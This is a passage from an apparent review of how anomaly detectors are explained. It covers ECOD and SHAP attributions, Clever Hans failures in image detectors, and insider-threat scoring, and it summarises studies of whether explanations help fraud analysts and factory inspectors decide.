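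This is strong evidence that accurate detection doesn't guarantee useful explanations. Stanzione and colleagues tested only the detectors' own scores, so the result isn't evidence that post-hoc methods do better. They did ask five large language models with no special training to name an affected measurement, and the models were right only 1 to 2% of the time on average.

When a server fails, measurements elsewhere in the system may also become unusual, but the labels count only the failed component's measurements as correct. An explanation could therefore list the most unusual measurements accurately and still score low.

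The most unusual measurement is not necessarily the cause. *Graph-Free Root Cause Analysis* (Pham, 2026) describes a service that calls a slow database several times for each request. With nine calls, the service's added delay is nine times the database's, but its normal random variation is only three times as large. The service therefore looks three times as abnormal as the database causing the delay.

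Pham gets around this by looking for components that are unusual both internally (in processor use, for example) and externally (in response time). A component that is waiting for a faulty one usually has only the external symptoms. On 735 failures in three software systems, the method ranked the faulty component first in 68% of cases, averaged over the types of failure, compared with about 56% for the best of twelve other methods. Someone has to label each measurement as internal or external beforehand, which a purely statistical explanation doesn't require.

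Tail probabilities are also a problem for large failures because they don't distinguish between values beyond the range of past data. If a bank has 1,000 past payments, a new payment slightly above the largest and one a hundred times larger both have a right tail probability of 1/1,001, so ECOD gives both a term of 6.91. When a failure pushes twenty measurements out of range at once, all twenty tie for the top rank in ECOD's explanation.

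### Few tests against explained autoencoders

Independent tests that compare the explanations from COPOD or ECOD with SHAP explanations of an autoencoder are hard to find. Most studies compare post-hoc methods only with each other.

In a typical comparison from 2024, *Assessment of Explainable Anomaly Detection for Monitoring of Cold Rolling Process*, Jakubowski, Stanisz and colleagues simulated a steel mill with 42 variables and four kinds of fault. They applied SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals to eight detectors. An autoencoder detected the faults best, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.81, against 0.60 for LOF and 0.39 for Isolation Forest. But the researchers tuned all the detectors with labels, which many factories don't have.

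SHAP was the most faithful method for every detector. Jakubowski and colleagues measured faithfulness by replacing 20 random features at a time and checking whether the features' combined attribution predicted the change in the score. Shapley values are averages of such changes, so SHAP was likely to do well on this test. Most explanations attributed the anomaly to nearly all 42 variables. The exception was motor failure, which affected a single variable. There, SHAP's explanations of the autoencoders often included only a few variables.

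Because the faults were simulated, the researchers could have checked whether the explanations named the right variables, but none of their four quality measures tested this. They also didn't test the autoencoder's own errors, so the study can't show whether SHAP improved on them.

The closest independent test is *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (Suhr, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken, 2026), which compared SHAP on an autoencoder with a method that ranks features by how extreme each value is on its own. Such rankings often use the negative logarithm of a tail probability, which *Toward Universal Laws of Outlier Propagation* (2025) defines as an outlier score. Each term in ECOD's score is the same quantity. Suhr et al. also included COPOD, but only as a detector.

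One test used a light tunnel, a laboratory device in which it was known which variables affect which others. When the faults were strong, the best method, which had the correct causal graph, found about 90% of the altered variables, and SHAP on the autoencoder did about as well. The ranking by single features did worse. Suhr and colleagues were surprised by SHAP's success and suggest that the tunnel made the task easy for it because effects there pass through at most two steps. On measurements of proteins in human cells, where the changes were weaker, every method did badly.

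These results favour the explained autoencoder, at least for strong faults in a simple system. They conflict with the WAND paper's results on planted marginal anomalies, where ECOD's terms beat SHAP, but SHAP was applied to a different detector there. Neither experiment used data similar enough to a bank's to show which explanation its analysts should prefer.

Suhr and colleagues also show that an attribution can name the right feature without revealing whether its value is an error. In New York taxi records, they found a 9.4-mile trip that supposedly took 0.2 minutes and ended where it began, so the distance was almost certainly a recording error. Two other trips had fares of 52 dollars that didn't fit their distance or duration, but these were correct because trips to or from JFK airport had a flat rate. An attribution could correctly name the distance in the first case and the fare in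 the other two, but the analyst still wouldn't know that only the distance needs correcting.

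## When an explanation justifies trust in a detector

If a detector flags a damaged part and the explanation marks the damage, that explanation alone doesn't show that the detector will find damage on new parts next month, because it covers a single record under today's conditions. An explanation that marks the wrong place is more informative, since it gives an inspector a reason to distrust the detector even if its AUROC is excellent.

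### Right alarms for the wrong reasons

In *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020) looked for detectors that flag the right images for the wrong reasons. They used handwritten digits with artificial damage and MVTec, a set of photographs of 15 kinds of product and material. The abnormal pixels are known in both datasets.

Kauffmann and colleagues compared three detectors and explained all of them with a form of layer-wise relevance propagation. The first, kernel density estimation, scores an image by its pixel-by-pixel distances from the normal training images. The second is an autoencoder. The third, a deep one-class network, measures distances between features from a pretrained image classifier.

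The "Clever Hans score" is the AUROC minus the cosine similarity between the explanation and the abnormal pixels. The similarity is 1 if the explanation marks only those pixels, and all of them equally strongly, and 0 if it misses them all. The table shows the MVTec category with the highest score for each detector.

| Detector | Category | AUROC | Similarity | Clever Hans score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
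| Kernel density estimation | Wood | 0.947 | 0.321 | 0.626 |
| Autoencoder | Bottle | 0.950 | 0.259 | 0.691 |
| Deep one-class network | Toothbrush | 0.964 | 0.204 | 0.760 |

In the wood example, the defect was a few small holes, but most of the density model's score came from the grain stripes, which undamaged wood also has. In a photograph of a bottle with a large contamination in the middle, the autoencoder's score came mainly from fine details near the edge.

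Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these failures to the structure of the detectors, not a shortage of data. When images have very many pixels, a new image is almost equally far from every training image, so the density model's score is close to the squared distance from the average training image. Averaging many images of wood presumably blurs the grain, so the sharp grain in any real image counts as a deviation. The autoencoder failed on the bottle because it could reproduce the contamination more easily than some of the normal detail.

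A low similarity can mean that the score came from the wrong part of the image or from only a small part of the defect, and one has to look at the pictures to tell which. An explanation that marked every pixel equally would get 0.2 if the defect covered 4% of the image. One that marked only a tenth of the defective pixels, and nothing else, would get 0.32, the same as the density model on wood.

Kauffmann and colleagues also combined the detectors by putting their scores on a common scale and averaging them. The combination had a lower average AUROC on MVTec than the deep network but also a lower Clever Hans score, and they judged it the best overall. Its explanations were still "relatively far from the ground-truth". They expected it to work better on new data but didn't test this.

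### A flaw that better images exposed

The group's later paper, *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024), tested what happens when conditions change. Its main detector was a very simple one that scores an image by its squared distance from the most similar training images. It reached an average F1 score of 0.92 on five MVTec categories.

Kauffmann and colleagues first shrank the photographs with software that keeps some pixels and drops the rest, which leaves fine noise. When they switched to software that smooths the image while shrinking it, the images improved, but the detector's F1 score fell to 0.80 and the share of defects it missed rose from 4% to 26%.

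As with DTE-NP, the squared distance splits exactly into one term per feature, and here each feature is a pixel. The pixel explanations mostly marked the real defects, with some weight on the background. The researchers learned why the background had weight only when they split the score by *frequency*, which is how finely the brightness alternates across the image.

Two neighbouring pixels are enough to see the difference. A stain darkens both by 1, while noise darkens one by 1 and brightens the other by 1. Each pixel adds 1² to the squared distance in both cases, so an explanation by pixel can't tell the stain from the noise. But if the two changes are *a* and *b*, the same total also splits into a shared part and an alternating part:

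*a*² + *b*² = (*a* + *b*)²/2 + (*a* − *b*)²/2.

The stain gives 2 + 0 and the noise gives 0 + 2. Smoothing replaces both pixels with their average, which keeps the stain's contribution and removes the noise's.

Much of the detector's score came from such fine alternation. When the new software removed it, all the scores fell and many defects no longer stood out enough to raise an alarm. Blurring the images before detection largely solved the problem, and the F1 score was then 0.94 on the old images and 0.93 on the new ones. Without the blur, PatchCore, a far more sophisticated detector that uses a pretrained network, also fell from 0.92 to 0.85.

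A post-hoc analysis therefore found a flaw that the usual accuracy test had missed, and pointed to the repair. A person could check every term in the flawed detector's sum, so a readable sum does not guarantee sound reasons. Changes like this are common in practice. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) gives the examples of different lighting and recording devices from different manufacturers.

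### When the score depends on who someone is

A detector that is right for the wrong reasons can do more harm when it scores people. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (Angdembay, 2026) examined detectors that look for employees who misuse their access, for instance by copying confidential files. A language model learns from simulated logs of ordinary workers. The anomaly score for a working day is the model's average prediction error over the words and word fragments in that day's log.

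This average splits exactly into a part for the worker's profile, such as job and personality fields, and a part for behaviour, such as logins. Angdembay compared each insider's days of misuse with the same person's normal days. The full score had an AUROC of 0.684, the profile part 0.523 and the behaviour part 0.851, so the profile fields made the score worse at picking out the days of misuse. The usual AUROC isn't designed to show this, because over 99% of the pairs it compares are days of two different people.

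Explanations of such detectors often name patterns of activity inside the network that are stronger on days of misuse. When Angdembay removed five of these patterns, the model predicted behaviour less well, so it did rely on them. But its predictions worsened more on matched normal days than on days of misuse, so the patterns were not specific to misuse.

When Angdembay compared the insiders with a different group of workers in an exploratory analysis, many of the selected patterns changed. The five originally chosen were active on only 14 of 73 new days of misuse, all from two people. An investigator who knew only that these patterns are more active on days of misuse could easily have overestimated them. Even a well-supported explanation of such a score is not evidence of malicious intent, and Angdembay cites professional guidance that separates detecting an anomaly from the inquiry that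 follows.

### Do explanations help people decide?

Developers can use explanations to find flaws in a detector without time pressure, but analysts have only about a minute per alert, and experimental results are mixed on whether explanations help them.

In two studies, the same three professional fraud analysts reviewed real payments to an online retailer for which a random forest had given an uncertain fraud score. In the earlier study, *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), half of the payments were fraudulent. Amarasinghe later repeated it with the real share of 15% and more payments per condition, and let the analysts pass cases to a senior colleague. Amarasinghe's study also measured the revenue lost through wrong decisions and added fake explanations made of random or irrelevant features.

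| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, first study | Seconds per payment | Revenue lost, second study | Seconds per payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment data only | 62.0% | 59.5 | 9.5% | 79.2 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 8.9% | 51.3 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 9.7% | 67.3 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 10.0% | 65.6 |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 11.6% | 57.7 |
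| Data, score and random features | | | 9.0% | 56.3 |
| Data, score and irrelevant features | | | 9.7% | 62.2 |

In the first study, explanations seem to restore most of the accuracy that analysts lost when they saw the score, but the differences between the score alone and the score with an explanation were not statistically significant. In the second, no explanation reduced the losses, and the real explanations as a group slowed the analysts down. Random features did no worse than the real explanations. The analysts nevertheless felt more confident, and were sure of 36% of their decisions with LIME, compared with 24% with the score alone.

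These results don't rule out a moderate effect. Each condition in the second study had only about 75 frauds. Analysts caught 49% of the frauds with the score alone and between 38% and 41% with real explanations, a difference that could be due to chance. The analysts also worked through the stages in a fixed order, so practice may have affected the results.

An experiment at a Siemens factory had a much more favourable result. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) had 48 workers inspect 200 photographs of circuit boards, 28 of them defective. All the workers saw a reference photograph and a quality score from an AI system, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heat map of suspected defects.

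Workers who saw only the system's score reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on good and defective boards) of 88.6%, while those who also saw the heat map reached 96.3%. The system alone reached 95.6%, so workers who saw only the score would have done better by always following it. Workers with the heat map overruled 96.9% of the system's wrong predictions, compared with 86.4% for those without it, and took no longer.

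The same paper contains the radiology experiment that Hatherley and colleagues cite in defence of post-hoc explanations. The heat maps raised overall accuracy, mainly because the radiologists followed correct predictions more often. But they overruled 50.8% of wrong predictions, compared with 57.7% without heat maps. An explanation can therefore improve overall accuracy while people catch fewer of the machine's mistakes.

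One likely reason for the difference between the factory and the fraud team is that the factory workers could check the explanation more easily. A worker can compare a marked spot with the reference photograph and see that a component is missing. A fraud analyst who learns that the shipping address raised the score still has to find out whether the address is suspicious. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) supports this account with a maze experiment, in which people followed bad advice less often when the explanation made it more obvious that the AI's path went through a wall.

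ECOD's explanations may have the same limitation as the fraud team's. An analyst can confirm in seconds that only one payment in 200 was as large, but this doesn't show whether the cardholder made the payment.

The evidence for security analysts is more limited. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2026) gave 12 analysts and 12 graduate students 16 simulated alerts each, four with each of four styles of explanation.

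| Style | Correct decisions | Seconds per alert | Reported workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 |
| Short text | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 |
| What-if conditions | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 |
| Confidence bar with optional details | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 |

The novices sometimes accepted the short texts uncritically. Every condition included an explanation, although a confidence bar is close to a bare score. The recommendations came from a template based on a language model, not from an anomaly detector. Rajhans works for Palo Alto Networks, which sells security software.

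Asking people which explanations they prefer is a poor substitute for measuring the decisions they make with them. *PARs* (2023) asked 30 people who use anomaly detection for maintenance, process monitoring or network security to rank six forms of explanation. Rules came first for 24 participants, well ahead of SHAP and LIME. But they were asked to assume that every explanation was accurate, and they made no decisions based on the explanations. The fraud analysts' extra confidence with LIME shows that such opinions can reveal little about performance.

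None of these experiments compared native with post-hoc explanations. Jesus and colleagues could test only post-hoc methods because they were not allowed to change the retailer's model. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) describes the closest evidence, a study in which 1,250 lay people predicted a model's output better when it had two features instead of eight and they could see the weights. This suggests that short, readable models are easier to follow, but an analyst has to judge the payment, not predict the model's score. The paper also describes physicians who relied too much on a diagnostic system when its explanations were more detailed.

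### Explanations that change too easily

An analyst has little reason to trust an explanation that would change with another method or a slightly different record. *AnomalyAID* (2024) applied six explanation methods, including LIME, SHAP and COIN, to one network record that a single detector had flagged. The explanations disagreed, and an analyst would have no obvious way to choose between them.

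One can test an explanation's stability by changing a record slightly and explaining it again. If the same features contribute to the score in nearly the same amounts, the explanation should barely change. LIME can fail this test even when the record stays the same, because it relies on randomly altered copies of the record. Jesus and colleagues fixed the random seed and used 5,000 copies to limit this variation.

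However, their LIME explanations varied too little from one payment to the next. One feature appeared in 90% of them, and only 34 of the 111 available features appeared in any. Stability alone doesn't make explanations useful, because a method that always cited the payment amount would also be perfectly stable.

Native explanations can also be unstable. ECOD's published score is the largest of three totals, and an analyst might look only at the terms of that total. Suppose one of 200 payments has the largest amount and the second-shortest distance from home, and both features have a long right tail. The right-tail total is larger than the left-tail total, 5.30 to 4.61, and almost all of it comes from the amount. If the payment instead had the second-largest amount and the shortest distance, the left-tail total would be larger by the same margin, and almost all of it would come from the distance.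 Moving each value by one rank reverses the explanation. In PyOD's version of the score, the same move would change each term by only 0.69.

A test of an explanation can be as fragile as the explanation itself. When Angdembay removed patterns from a language model, he had to compare the result with a control, the most similar change that left the patterns intact. But there are several reasonable ways to measure similarity. In 33 of 34 runs, moving at most 18% of the way between two standard measures was predicted to cancel the effect. These moves actually removed at least 58% of the effect or reversed it, while random moves of the same size left it largely intact. The risk of a misleading result is therefore greatest when someone chooses the measure after seeing the results.

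### Deliberate manipulation

Someone who wants a particular explanation may be able to get it without falsifying anything. With the average record as background, SHAP attributed none of the anomaly to the pump's stuck sensor, while Takeishi's method attributed about half of it to the sensor. In a dispute over the fault, the sensor's manufacturer could present the SHAP result, and every number in it would be accurate. Angdembay recommends making such choices in advance and disclosing the comparison group, and cites evidence that a search for a preferred explanation can be hard to detect from its results.

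A dishonest supplier could build a detector that recognises the unrealistic records SHAP and LIME create, then applies a harmless rule to them and a different rule to real payments. The explanation would then describe the harmless rule. Senoner and colleagues acknowledge that explanations can be deliberately fooled, and Amarasinghe cites research in which misleading explanations led people to trust biased models.

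This trick doesn't work on a detector that adds up published terms, because anyone with the data can recalculate the score. But the owner still chooses which columns the detector uses. A bank could leave out nationality and include a postcode that reveals much the same thing, and an accurate explanation would list the postcode rather than nationality.

An explanation of a wrong answer can be convincing even when the supplier is honest. *UNAD+* (2026) used LIME to explain a network security system, and the explanations were just as readable for attacks the system had misclassified. They showed which features had pushed the prediction towards the wrong class. This helps a developer who knows the answer was wrong, but the explanation may reassure an analyst who doesn't know.

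### Finding errors in data reported to the Bundesbank

Financial supervisors need explanations for a more practical reason. The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, collects detailed records from financial firms, including the holdings of investment funds. *Explaining Anomalies using Denoising Autoencoders for Financial Tabular Data* (Sattarov, Herurkar and Hees, 2023), a technical report from its research data centre, explains that fixed rules catch only the kinds of error someone has anticipated. A detector could find others, but a flag on a record with over a hundred columns is of limited use, because staff need to know which field looks wrong so that they can ask the firm about it. The report describes this as a working need, not a legal duty.

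They used a *denoising* autoencoder, which learns to turn deliberately damaged records back into the originals. For each field, it gives a suggested value and a number for how likely an error is. If *x* is a standardised numeric value and *x̂* the suggestion, this number is

1 − exp(−(*x* − *x̂*)²).

A field that differs by one standard deviation scores 0.63, and one that differs by two scores 0.98. The record's anomaly score is the sum of its field scores, so the explanation comes from the detector itself and adds up exactly. Sattarov and colleagues call the field scores "confidence", but the scores are not measured error rates. In a field that is hard to predict, a difference of two standard deviations may be ordinary.

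The table shows the average precision of three methods for identifying numeric fields that contained errors. The first three datasets had artificial errors, and the fund holdings had real ones.

| Dataset | Each column modelled separately | Ordinary autoencoder, clean training data | Denoising autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card defaults | 0.444 | 0.476 | 0.617 |
| Personal incomes | 0.626 | 0.493 | 0.528 |
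| Online payment fraud | 0.819 | 0.510 | 0.784 |
| Fund holdings | 0.083 | 0.039 | 0.098 |

Sattarov and colleagues think the ordinary autoencoder did worse because its errors spread to neighbouring fields. Denoising helped, but modelling each column separately was still better on two of the datasets. The artificial numeric errors were typically several standard deviations in size, so many were easy to spot in a single column. For categorical fields, the denoising network was clearly better than modelling columns separately on all four datasets.

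Every method did badly on the real errors. Only about one in five of the records that the denoising network ranked highest contained an error, and PCA did almost as well. The network's suggested values for categorical fields were also less accurate than those of the separate column models, so the staff could not accept its corrections without checking them.

The firm that submitted a record can usually say whether the field named in the explanation was wrong, and its answer shows whether the explanation named the right field. By keeping these answers, a supervisor could gradually build up the labels needed to measure how often the explanations are correct.
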